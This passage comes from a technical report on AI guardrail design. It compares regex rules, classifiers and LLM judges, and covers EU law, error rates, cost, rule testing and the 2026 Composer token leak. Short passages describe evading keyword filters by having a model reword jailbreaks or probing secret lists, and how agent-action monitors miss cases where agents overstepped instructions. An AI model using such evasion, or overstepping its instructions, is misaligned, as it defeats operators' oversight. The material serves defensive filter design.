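Some classifiers come close to this. If a model weighs single words and word pairs, as Shire and Kim's does, an analyst can list how much each word or pair added to the score. For a neural classifier, an analyst can delete words one at a time and see how the score changes. This often finds the influential words, but it can miss a combination that affects the score only as a whole.

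An LLM judge can write out its reasons, which are easier to read than a list of weights but less reliable as an explanation of what caused the decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had several models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. Models that reached the same decision tended to cite the same parts of the policy, while models that disagreed cited very different parts. Each explanation fitted its own model's decision, so a user reading one could not tell whether another model would have decided differently.

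Weng and colleagues describe a case in which a judge's verdict depended on the order of the policy rather than on the text being judged. An AI agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge called its behaviour unsafe in every run. When the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the top, without changing their meaning, the verdict became "safe". The exceptions had no bearing on the case, so a correct reading of the policy could not explain the change.

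Users can know what triggered a filter without knowing whether there was a good reason for the rule. When ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", users could see that the name was the cause, but not why the name was on the list.

### Changing part of a filter

If a filter blocks any message that matches at least one rule, adding a rule can only block more messages, and only those that match the new rule. A new rule can still block many messages, as Google found when its weapons filter blocked searches for Burgundy wine.

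Retraining a classifier offers no such guarantee. A new version can be just as accurate overall and still reverse decisions unrelated to the added examples. As a rough indication of scale, Gomez and colleagues found that two models that differed only in their random seed disagreed on about one hard text in 12. Changing the threshold is much safer. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 releases only the messages that score between those values, and an operator can count such messages in last month's log beforehand.

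An LLM judge is easy to change because its policy is ordinary text, but rewriting that text can have unintended effects. Weng and colleagues measured these effects on judges that decide whether an agent's behaviour is safe. They had three people confirm that each supposedly equivalent rewrite kept the original meaning, and they subtracted the disagreement that occurs between identical runs.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes after moving the exceptions | Changes after switching from a strict to a lenient policy |
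|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

Nearly every change in the last column went from "unsafe" to "safe", as someone writing a more lenient policy would want. But the same rewrite changed twice as many verdicts for one judge as for another, so the policy writer could not have known the size of the effect without testing. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary traffic would probably show smaller changes throughout.

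The only large model in the test, GPT-5.6-sol, made no extra changes when the exceptions moved, so better models may largely solve this part of the problem. It was still among the least repeatable judges. The ranking of the judges also depended on the policy, so an operator has to test them on the policy it uses.

When researchers added version numbers, review notes and similar details to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, though some would have changed on a rerun anyway. Operators should record such details in the log rather than in the text given to the judge.

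### One blocked message and two records

Suppose a customer asks Acme's support chatbot why a key doesn't work and pastes in the dummy key printed in Acme's manual. The chatbot's filter blocks the message. The table shows what the log might contain if the filter were a pattern rule and if it were a classifier.

| Field | Pattern rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Rule ACME-KEY-01 | Model "secret-detector" |
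| Version | 3 | 2.4, software build 118 |
| Finding | Characters 15 to 55 match, starting "acme_EXAM" | Score of 0.93 |
| Condition for blocking | "acme_" followed by 36 letters or digits | Score above 0.80 |
| Person responsible | R. Osei, who wrote the rule | L. Marsh, who set the threshold |
| Purpose | Keep live keys out of chats | Keep live keys out of chats |

The log keeps only the start of the match, because a log of live keys would itself be a serious leak. The score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance that the key is live, and Presidio's fixed confidence scores are not probabilities either.

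The customer appeals, pointing out that the key comes from the manual. With the rule's record, a reviewer can compare the match with the manual, confirm the mistake and add an exception for that exact string. The exception works for every customer who pastes the same dummy key, and it can't let any other key through. If the customer objects to the rule itself, the reviewer knows whom to ask.

With the classifier's record, the reviewer can rerun version 2.4 to confirm the score, test the message without the key, and overturn the decision for this customer. Preventing the next mistake is harder. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would clear the message, but it would also release every real key that scores between 0.80 and 0.94. Adding the message to the training data might work, but it might also change other decisions. The reliable fix is to allow the manual's key by exact match, which adds a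 pattern rule to the classifier.

A rule's log is less useful when the harm depends on what a message means. If a threat filter blocked "I know which school your daughter goes to" because it contained the word "school", the log would show exactly why the message was blocked and that the rule was a bad one. The reviewer would still have to read the conversation to judge whether the message was a threat, as they would with a classifier.

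*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that the record of a disputed decision should answer. Acme's records answer most of them, including who decided, on what material and under which rule. They leave out what the decision does not establish (here, that the customer exposed a live key), what must stay true for it to hold (that Acme has not changed its key format), where the customer can appeal, and whether anyone can repeat the decision later. If the judge is hosted, repeating the decision may depend on the provider.

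A complete record can still be false. Brandes wrote automatic checks for empty fields and contradictions, and a false record passed all of them. An auditor therefore needs to rerun a sample of logged decisions and compare the results with the log. This is possible only if the operator keeps the sampled messages and old versions of its rules and models.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services moderate what their users post. Several of its duties apply to automated filters (Council of the EU, 2022).

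| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Online intermediaries of any size | Describe moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in the terms and conditions |
| 15 | The same, except most small companies | Report at least once a year on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate |
| 16 | Services that store users' content | Handle reports of illegal content in a "non-arbitrary" way and disclose any automation |
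| 17 | Services that store users' content | Give affected users a statement of reasons |
| 20 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision |

The statement of reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that the content breaks, and why the content breaks it. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision, and how the user can seek redress. These duties concern content that a service stores at a user's request. They may not cover a filter that blocks a prompt before a private chatbot processes it, although the person who wrote the prompt would find the same information useful.

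Nothing in these articles favours rules or classifiers. The Act refers only to "automated means", which covers both. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the public database where platforms file their statements has one field for automated detection and another for automated decisions, each with a few preset values, and neither field distinguishes a regex from a neural network.

Each method makes a different duty easier. A rule supplies the facts for a statement of reasons, because its record contains the words that triggered it. Article 17 also requires an explanation of why the post breaks the terms, which "your post matched rule 212" does not give. Classifiers make Article 15 reports slightly easier, because their developers normally measure error rates on labelled examples before release. People who write rules often skip that step, and reading a rule doesn't show how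 often it is wrong. A 2024 European Commission regulation, cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), sets templates for Article 15 reports.

Gomez and colleagues make a stronger argument against classifiers, based on international human rights law. They compare a company that deploys one of many equally accurate models to a judge who flips a coin, because the random seed decides whether some posts stay up. Users cannot appeal on this ground, since the deployed model gives no sign that another seed would have cleared the post. But the company makes this random choice only once. After that, a frozen classifier treats identical posts identically, which human moderators often fail to do. The argument supports human review of posts on which equally good models disagree, but not a ban on classifiers, which the researchers do not ask for.

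Platforms often fail to give useful reasons, whatever method they use. Brandes examined 25 statements in the public database, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule. The count is approximate because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Users may also receive more detail than the database holds, since its format has no field for how to appeal.

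### Where the case for rules weakens

One regex is easy to check, but a large filter can contain hundreds, and 200 rules form 19,900 pairs that might affect each other. Rules interact when one step changes the text that another receives, or when an exception overrides several rules. For example, replacing look-alike characters can stop a later rule for card numbers from matching, even though neither step is wrong on its own. Adding a rule to such a filter can therefore change how other rules behave, and the only way to learn what the whole filter does is to test it, as with a classifier.

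Operators can avoid much of this by running each rule on its own copy of the text, in the form that rule needs, and then combining the matches. Exceptions are safer when each applies to one named rule. These practices take little computing time, but they don't help with a regex so long that its author struggles to read it.

If a filter's word list is secret, the public can't check it, and can't predict what it will block any better than they could with a neural network. Article 14 of the DSA requires only a description of moderation tools, not the list itself. The audit of C4's training data was possible because the word list was public, but nobody outside OpenAI can audit ChatGPT's blocked names.

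Publishing the list lets evaders check a message against it before sending. This matters little for accidental leaks, so GitHub loses little by publishing the format of its tokens. Publishing a list of jailbreak phrases is riskier, because anyone who knew the phrases could have a model reword an attack to avoid them, as Maiorano did. Keeping the list secret gives limited protection, however, because a patient attacker can discover the entries by sending test messages, and can probe a classifier in the same way.

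An operator can give the full list of rules to an independent auditor and publish how often each category of rule fires and how often it is wrong. Appeals are more awkward, because telling users which words triggered a block also reveals the list to evaders, one entry at a time. The operator can show users a matched key or card number with little risk. It may have to show matched attack phrases only to the person reviewing the appeal, which leaves users with little more explanation than they would get with a classifier.

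## Combining rules and classifiers in one pipeline

Once Acme uses an exact match to exempt the dummy key in its manual, it is combining a pattern rule with its learned classifier. Most filters in use combine the two in this way. How well the combination works depends on which part can overrule the other and how often both make the same mistake.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens | Where it fits |
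|---|---|---|
| Rule overrides classifier | A match blocks the text, whatever the classifier decided | Things the operator never permits, such as a command that deletes every file |
| Rule proposes, classifier confirms | The classifier reads only what the rule matched | Rare targets with a recognisable form and many look-alikes, such as secrets |
| Classifier proposes, checksum confirms | Ordinary code tests the numbers that the classifier picked out | Identifiers whose type depends on context, such as tax numbers from several countries |
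| Parallel filters | Both read everything, and either can block | Different risks in the same text, such as leaked tokens and threats |

An override that can block text but can't unblock it works like parallel filters, because one detection is enough to stop the text. When one part proposes a block and the other has to confirm it, the text is stopped only if both detect something. The order of the parts affects the running cost and what gets logged, but rarely which texts the filter blocks.

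### What combining does to the error rates

In the hypothetical system described earlier, 100 of 1,000,000 daily messages contain a live key. The classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, compared with 90% and 0.001% for the rule.

Suppose first that the errors are independent, so the classifier is no more likely to miss a key when the rule misses it. Both miss a key with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so a filter that blocks when either one flags a message catches 99.5% of keys. Its false alarms are roughly the sum of the rule's and the classifier's, or about 5,010 a day. If the filter blocks only when both flag a message, recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and it blocks a harmless message about once every 20 days.

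| Filter | Keys caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Rule alone | 90 | About 10 |
| Either blocks, independent errors | 99.5 | About 5,010 |
| Either blocks, shared errors | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 85.5 | 0.05 |
| Both must agree, shared errors | 90 | About 10 |

The rows for shared errors show the opposite extreme, where the rule misses every key the classifier misses and the classifier flags every harmless string the rule flags. "Either blocks" then catches no more keys than the classifier alone. "Both must agree" gives the same results as the rule alone. Compared with independence, it catches a few more keys but raises 200 times as many false alarms.

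In practice, a rule and a classifier are likely to share some errors but not all. Base64 encoding can hide a key from both, and both flag a dummy key because it looks like a live one. If the classifier was trained on examples that the rule selected, its training data contains none of the keys that the rule misses. An operator can measure the shared misses by running both on the same labelled messages and counting the keys that neither finds.

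The table also shows that adding the rule to an existing classifier produces about ten more false alarms a day, while adding the classifier to an existing rule produces about 5,000 more.

Anthropic screens its coding agent's actions with a pipeline in which two stages must agree to flag an action, though both stages are models. A fast check gives a one-word answer, and a slower check reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises the company's results, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full pipeline wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the fast check alone missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%. The sample is small, but requiring agreement should raise the miss rate, because an action gets through if either stage passes it.

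### Giving a rule the last word

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers last updated in August 2026, shows how to let rules override an LLM's label. The LLM labels each user's post as safe, blocked or in need of review. Rules then check the post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords, and can change the label only to "blocked". In one example, a post praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. The LLM labels it safe, but the email rule blocks it. The log keeps the LLM's reasoning beside the rule's, so a reviewer can see that their results differed.

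A rule with this power has to be precise, because no later step corrects its false alarms. The email rule is a reasonable choice for a forum that bans contact details. The banned keywords are riskier because they bring back the Scunthorpe problem and prevent the LLM from correcting it.

Temporal's recipe also makes an LLM call on every post, including those that a rule would block anyway. Anthropic's deny rules for Claude Code avoid such unnecessary calls because they run first. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, use these rules to forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave other decisions to the classifier.

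Rules that override a classifier to *allow* text need more care, because no later stage will catch what they let through by mistake. Acme's exception should ignore the dummy key and still check the rest of the message. If it cleared the whole message, anyone could get a live key through by pasting the dummy key next to it.

### A word list that feeds a classifier

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for training data is the best-documented case of a rule that proposes candidates for a classifier. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats and then confirm that each term was relevant by itself. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. About 8% to 9% of documents contained at least two of these terms and went to the classifier.

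On labelled scientific documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test included web pages. Such a list would be a poor filter on its own if harmless documents were valuable, but recall matters far more than precision in a first stage.

The researchers set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so it cleared a document only when it found almost no sign of hazardous content. Filtering removed about 5% of documents from the final stage of training, and would have removed about 2% at a more usual threshold of 0.5.

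The classifier made little difference to how much hazardous knowledge the filter kept out. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7% on two tests of such knowledge. Models trained on filtered text averaged 29.9% with the word list alone and 30.5% when the classifier reviewed the list's matches throughout training. On general knowledge, their scores were 55.5% with the word list alone and 57.4% with both stages. The researchers trained one model of each kind, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

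Most of the computation for the filter went into generating and labelling examples for the classifier. Based on the published figures, running the classifier on the flagged documents probably took about 0.25% as much computation as training the model. Running it on every document would have raised this to perhaps 3%, or less if the flagged documents were longer than average. A developer who distrusted the word list could therefore have left it out and added little computation relative to training.

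The 98% recall may overstate recall on ordinary web text. All the labelled web pages came from documents that the word list had already flagged, so the test could not include hazardous pages that the list had missed. The classifier was trained on the same selection, so its accuracy on unflagged pages is also unknown.

GitHub's LLM check on suspected secrets has the same limit.

### A classifier that feeds a checksum

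A nine-digit number could be a Canadian social insurance number, which has to pass the Luhn check, or a US social security number, which has no checksum. A classifier can use the surrounding words to decide between them, and the program can then apply the right test. Running the classifier first takes more compute than running a checksum on every string of digits, but without it the program could apply the wrong test.

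Hsu and Berlin designed Cisco's detector for this arrangement, and it also has a confirmation step inside the model. One part of the model detects which types of identifier occur in the text, and another marks where each identifier begins and ends. The detector keeps a marked string only if the first part also detected its type. This check lets the second part use a lower threshold and find more identifiers without flagging many more look-alikes.

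A customer may mistype one digit of a real card number, so the operator can mask numbers that fail the checksum and block only messages containing a number that passes.

### Dividing the work by type of data

Parallel filters work best when each looks for what it detects well. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a system that uses a small model for names, addresses and harmful content, and rules for identifiers with a fixed format. Presidio divides personal data in much the same way. Minko and colleagues also ran the models alone on every type, so readers can check whether the division was right. The table shows F1 on their Russian-language benchmark for the rules and for Omni, the largest of their three models.

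| Type | Rules | Omni alone |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Access token | 100% | 66.7% |
| Card number | 95.5% | 69.4% |
| Social insurance number | 95.5% | 75.5% |
| Card security code | 94.7% | 40.5% |
| Taxpayer number | 88.0% | 96.6% |
| Phone number | 60.4% | 87.2% |
| Passport number | 49.6% | 60.6% |

The rules also scored higher on three kinds of business registration number. But the model was better on taxpayer, passport and phone numbers, even though the finished system uses rules for all three. Having a format is therefore not enough to justify a rule. People write phone numbers in many ways, and a Russian passport number is ten digits that could be many other things. The same team wrote the rules and the benchmark, which has only 70 synthetic examples of each type, so the scores may overstate how well the rules work.

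Rules can also clean up a model's output, with mixed results. Omni alone scored 6.6% on addresses because it marked the city, street and flat number separately, while the benchmark labels each address as one continuous span. Merging the pieces raised the score to 54.6%. The same step lowered Omni's score on names from 83.1% to 52.3%, but slightly raised a smaller model's score. Because the effect depends on the model, an operator who changes the model needs to test the rules again.

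Meta's LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) is a set of filters for AI agents, each aimed at a different risk. A trained classifier checks for jailbreaks, an LLM inspects the agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking, and CodeShield looks for insecure code. Developers can add their own scanners by writing a regex or an LLM prompt.

CodeShield consists entirely of rules. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, some are regexes and others use Semgrep, which matches the structure of code regardless of line breaks and spacing. Insecure code is easier to match with rules than most harmful text because code has to follow the fixed form of a programming language, and misspelling the name of a dangerous function causes an error. Weaknesses caused by a missing safeguard, such as a check on who is logged in, are harder to describe in a pattern.

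*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's assessment of cybersecurity risks from its Llama 3 models, reports that the rules behind CodeShield had 96% precision and 79% recall on generated code that people had labelled, with 50 samples per programming language. The code came from prompts designed to produce insecure answers, and Meta's rules flagged 31% to 39% of its largest model's responses to such prompts. If about 40% of the labelled code was insecure, the false positive rate was about 2%. In a project where one sample in 20 is insecure, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 65%, which is good enough for a warning but perhaps not for silently deleting code.

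Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses rules for much less. In *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, a machine-learning model handles all 31 built-in types of personal data, including card numbers, IBANs and AWS's own access keys. Regexes are for formats that only the customer knows, such as booking IDs. This is surprising for IBANs and access keys, whose distinctive forms a rule can test. AWS says its model needs context and advises against sending it single words or short phrases, so a customer might add a regex for access keys pasted without surrounding text. A regex can't calculate a checksum, so a customer who wants one has to run it in separate code.

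AWS's regexes also can't use lookaround, which tests neighbouring text without including it in the match. A rule that recognises a postcode by the state code before it would have to mask both. The filter doesn't check what a model sends to a tool or what the tool returns, which is a more serious gap for agents. If an agent passes a customer's email address to a program that writes files, AWS's filter leaves the address unmasked. The operator needs another filter there, even if it is only a few regexes.

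### Time and money

The following times come from different machines and kinds of text, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Regexes on a résumé (Yashwant and colleagues) | 0.2 ms |
| One regex in NeMo Guardrails, on a laptop | 6 ms |
| GLiNER Guard's small models, on a data-centre GPU | 19–20 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, on the same GPU | 51 ms |
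| CodeShield's first layer | Up to 60 ms |
| Injection classifier in NeMo Guardrails, on a laptop | About 90 ms |
| CodeShield's second layer | About 300 ms |
| WildGuard, a safety model with 7 billion parameters, on the same GPU as GLiNER Guard | 744 ms |

The NeMo Guardrails times come from a September 2026 tutorial by Rob Geada of Red Hat, which supports this open-source framework with NVIDIA. The tutorial also compares accuracy on 13 prompts, of which a list of several dozen regexes classified 5 correctly and the classifier 12. One regex, `enter .* mode`, blocked someone who wanted to put a laptop into recovery mode. Geada chose eight of the prompts to expose weaknesses in the regexes, so these scores are not error rates, but the risk of such mistakes would justify the extra 84 milliseconds.

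When a fast check decides which texts need a slow one, the average time per text is

time of the fast check + share passed on × time of the slow check

CodeShield resolves about 90% of inputs in its first layer, so most scans finish in under 70 milliseconds. The time saving disappears if the fast check forwards too many inputs to the slower one. Minko and colleagues combined their small model with YuFeng-XGuard on a public set of safety prompts. The small model alone scored an F1 of 66.2%, and YuFeng-XGuard alone 85.8%. When the small model forwarded the 62% of prompts on which its confidence was lowest, the pair scored 81.1%. At the speeds in the table, the pair would average 20 + 0.62 × 51 ≈ 52 milliseconds per prompt, slightly longer than running YuFeng-XGuard on every prompt.

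Ordinary traffic contains fewer difficult prompts, so the share passed on would probably be lower. With WildGuard as the second stage, passing on the same 62% would cut the average time from 744 milliseconds to about 480. A regex that takes a fraction of a millisecond saves time if it keeps even one text in a hundred from reaching the model.

For a customer of a cloud service, price may matter more than speed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for Europe lists regexes and word filters as free. The personal data model costs about €0.17 per 1,000 text units, and the harmful content filters cost about €0.26. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so a service that checks a million short messages a day would pay about €63,000 a year for the personal data model and €94,000 for the content filters. Checking the chatbot's answers as well would at least double this.

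These prices can fall quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units. An operator who chose rules mainly to save money should repeat the calculation every year or so.

### When a stage fails

Models return no result more often than regexes do. Minko and colleagues tested GLiNER2, the general model they based their own on, under heavy load. About 13% of requests failed or timed out in one software setup, while none failed in two others. Anyone who runs such a model has to decide in advance how to handle messages it fails to check.

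A filter "fails open" if it lets text through unchecked when its classifier doesn't respond, and "fails closed" if it blocks that text. Failing open lets an attacker switch the filter off, for example by flooding it with requests or sending a text long enough to cause a timeout. If the filter fails closed, users lose the chatbot whenever the classifier is down.

How a pipeline should respond when its classifier is unavailable depends on where the filter is used. A developer filtering training data can set a document aside and try again later. An agent should not run an unchecked command unless it is on an allowlist, since some commands can't be undone and the agent can usually wait. A homework chatbot could reasonably keep answering for a few minutes with only its rules in place, but a chatbot that gives medical advice probably should not.

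Temporal's recipe tries a failed LLM call up to three times. It stops immediately on errors that a retry can't fix, such as a request for a model that the provider has withdrawn. But it applies its rules only after the LLM has answered, so an LLM outage also stops the checks for email addresses and phone numbers. An operator can avoid this by running the rules first, which also saves the cost of some LLM calls.

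Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if there are few of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people who reviewed their coding agent's commands one at a time blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people, but the decline in people's blocking rate doesn't depend on that comparison. Axelsson predicted something similar for security staff who see too many false alarms.

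In the hypothetical system, "either blocks" would send a reviewer about 5,100 messages a day, or 85 hours of work at a minute each. The operator can reduce this by handling messages according to whether the rule, the classifier or both flagged them. If the errors are independent, both flag about 86 messages a day, nearly all of which contain live keys, and the filter can block those automatically. The rule alone flags about 15 more, including four or five real keys, which a person can review in 15 minutes. The classifier alone flags about 5,000, of which nine or ten contain keys. The filter can mask the suspicious string in these and let the rest of the message through without human review.

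## Testing rules and keeping them current

To choose between these arrangements, an operator needs to know how often each rule is wrong. It has to test each rule before release and keep testing afterwards, because issuers change their formats.

### A test procedure

Suppose Acme wants to release the rule for its own keys, `acme_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`. It can proceed in seven steps:

1. Collect real keys as people actually paste them, and harmless strings that resemble keys.
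2. Try the rule on examples that its author has not seen.
3. Set a limit on false alarms before looking at any live results.
4. Run the rule on live traffic without blocking anything, and have someone read the matches.
5. Turn on blocking for a small share of users, then for everyone.
6. Log every match, to show which rules still fire.
7. Retire rules that no longer catch anything useful.

A handful of examples is enough to find several faults in Acme's rule.

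| Text | Should it match? | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| A key with a full stop directly after it | Yes | Yes |
| A key that an email program has split over two lines | Yes | No |
| "Our keys start with acme_" | No | No |
| "acme_" followed by a 40-character file hash | No | Yes |
| The dummy key in Acme's manual | No | Yes |

Acme can fix the fourth row by rejecting any match followed directly by another letter or digit. Requiring a space there instead would miss the key in the first row. GitGuardian has changed many of its detectors, including those for GitHub and Stripe tokens, to catch secrets followed directly by punctuation.

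Acme's limit on false alarms determines how much harmless text it needs for testing. If a rule flags none of *n* randomly chosen harmless messages, its actual false positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a test on 1,000 messages with no false alarms, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day in a system that handles a million messages a day. To confirm a limit of ten a day, Acme would need to test about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm, and few companies have that many outside their live traffic.

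GitHub's *Defining custom patterns for secret scanning* describes a similar procedure for customers who write their own rules. The customer first tries the rule on a sample string, then does a "dry run" that lists up to 1,000 matches without alerting anyone. The customer can turn on blocking only after the dry run has succeeded and they have published the rule.

A dry run shows false alarms but not misses. If Acme's rule misses ten keys in every million messages, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one. Acme can learn more from keys that users report or that its classifier catches.

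To decide which rules to keep, Acme needs to know what each one adds. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) scores rules for malicious email by averaging two numbers: the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and the share that are malicious and missed by every other rule. Suppose one rule flags 100 emails, of which 90 are malicious and 9 are malicious emails that every other rule missed. It scores (0.90 + 0.09) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.50. Another rule flags 100 emails, of which 70 are malicious and 60 were missed by every other rule, so it scores 0.65. The second rule is less precise, but without it the rules would miss 60 malicious emails, compared with 9 without the first.

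A rule that never fires may be broken, or what it detects may be rare. Acme can find out which by regularly sending a dead key in the right format through the filter. If the rule catches the test key, it works, and keeping it takes almost no resources. Acme should delete it only when what it detects no longer exists or another rule covers the same cases.

### A high score on familiar examples

The second step is the easiest to skip. Yang's AgentTrust, the rule set for agents' actions described earlier, shows what can go wrong. Yang compared it with 50 simple patterns and with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model from December 2024, used as a judge. The table shows how often each reached the right verdict on two sets of actions.

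| Method | 300 scenarios | 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Yang's main figure for the second set, 96.7%, comes from a separate run. AgentTrust's rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, compared with 1.3 seconds for the judge.

But Yang labelled the 300 scenarios and used them to develop the rules. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on them, the same score a filter would get by allowing everything, since 133 of the 300 actions were safe. The next version had 68 rules and scored 94.0%. The release includes 96 scenarios set aside for testing, but the 95.0% score covers all 300.

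Yang wrote the 630 scenarios after freezing the rules, which would have made them a fair test. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges in the paper that the result therefore does not measure performance on unseen data. The score before these additions would have indicated how the rules handle new scenarios. The 96.7% score shows that one person could write rules to fit nearly all of these actions without making many other decisions wrong.

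The judge had no such help, and its score hardly changed between the two sets. On the held-out examples described earlier, the rules scored between 48% and 56%, and four LLM judges scored about 84%. Those examples were mainly attacks that depend on meaning, so the rules' accuracy on ordinary new actions is probably between 48% and 95%. Maiorano's first keyword rules had the same weakness and matched none of 50 unseen prompts.

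A useful component can also look useless when a test contains few or no cases that need it. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands in plain form before applying its rules. When Yang turned this step off, results on the 300 scenarios didn't change, but the share of dangerous actions missed on the 630 rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. About 95 of the 630 contained disguised commands, but few of the 300 did. Another component, which looks for dangerous sequences of actions, made no difference on either set because both test one action at a time.

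### GitHub's 2026 token change

A rule that passes every test can still fail when an issuer changes its token format. GitHub's 2021 design gave each token a prefix and a fixed length, and many programs came to depend on both. In April 2026, GitHub announced a new format for installation tokens, which start with `ghs_` (GitHub, 2026). Apps connected to GitHub and automated jobs on GitHub Actions use these tokens.

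| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | `ghs_` and 36 letters or digits | `ghs_APPID_JWT` |
| Length | 40 characters | About 520, but it varies |
| Dots | None | Two |

APPID is the app's number. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a signed record in three parts with dots between them.

Suppose a new token begins `ghs_1234567_eyJ`. A scanner that uses `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` matches the prefix and the seven digits, but then reaches an underscore where the pattern requires 29 more letters or digits, so it misses the token. The regex given earlier for all five GitHub token types fails in the same way.

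GitHub advised developers not to check tokens against fixed patterns at all. That makes sense for a program that only uses tokens, but a scanner needs a pattern to find them. In May, GitHub (2026) recommended a regex that matches both formats:

`ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`

The regex allows dots, hyphens and underscores, and "{36,}" means 36 characters or more. Even GitHub, the issuer, had to revise its guidance on the regex, which it did on 26 May.

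The looser regex also matches a long variable name such as `ghs_installation_token_for_the_deployment_job`. If a token ends a sentence, the match includes the full stop. The extra character is harmless when a filter masks the match, but a live check would send the wrong string. A scanner can avoid both problems by keeping the old rule and adding a second one for the new format that requires a number, an underscore and three parts separated by dots. It still needs the old rule because GitHub did not change the tokens on servers that companies run themselves. During the rollout, developers could ask GitHub for a token in either format, so scanner maintainers had real examples to test.

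### How Composer exposed live tokens

The change broke Composer, a tool that PHP developers use to install libraries. Composer checks each GitHub token in its settings before using it, and since 2021 it had accepted only tokens that matched `^[.A-Za-z0-9_]+$`. The `^` and `$` make the rule apply to the whole token, so one forbidden character is enough to reject it. The new tokens use the Base64 variant for web addresses, which includes hyphens, a character the rule did not allow.

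Rejecting a valid token would only have been a nuisance, but Composer printed the full token in its error message. The message then went into the job's log, according to a security notice from Packagist (2026), the site that supplies Composer with libraries. Anyone can read that log on a public project.

GitHub Actions normally replaces a job's secrets in the log with asterisks, but only where it finds the exact string. According to Sansec's *Composer vulnerability leaks GitHub tokens, threatens PHP supply chain* (2026), the software that displayed the error broke up long lines and inserted colour codes, so the token never appeared as an unbroken string. Some archived logs show asterisks in one place and the whole token on the next line.

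Most of these tokens expire when the job ends, but an attacker can sometimes use one before then. In Sansec's tests, less than two seconds was enough to copy a token from a running job's log and use it to change the project's code. If the project were a popular library, an attacker could pass malicious code on to everyone who installed it. The token needed write permission, which older projects often grant by default.

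A user reported the leak publicly on the evening of 12 May, and Composer's maintainers released a fix within ten hours. GitHub temporarily withdrew the new format on 13 May. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-45793*, 2026).

The fix makes Composer accept hyphens, which solves the problem for this format. It also removes the token from the error message, which protects users the next time an issuer adopts a character the rule doesn't allow.

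Composer's rule validated tokens that users supplied rather than searching text for leaked ones. An outdated validation rule produces errors that people notice, while an outdated scanner just reports fewer secrets. Log maskers that look for a format can also fail silently. GitHub's masker avoids this by storing the exact secret, though line breaks and colour codes stopped it from working here.

Scanners often need such repairs. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) updated its detector for Azure DevOps tokens because their format had changed. A year later, GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169.1* (2026) announced that its generic detectors would no longer report GitHub tokens that fail a format check. This reduces false alarms, but if the check isn't updated when the format changes, the generic detectors can't serve as a backup because they will ignore the new tokens too.

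### Regexes that take too long

Some regexes take so long on certain texts that they stall the whole filter. Many regex programs use backtracking, which means they go back and try another way of matching when one fails. Consider `^(a+)+$`, which matches text made up only of the letter "a". The inner plus sign allows a group of one or more letters, and the outer one allows one or more groups. The program can divide "aaa" into groups in four ways: aaa, aa-a, a-aa and a-a-a. On "aaa!", each of these fails at the exclamation mark, but the program tries them all before giving up. With *n* letters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so each extra letter doubles the work.

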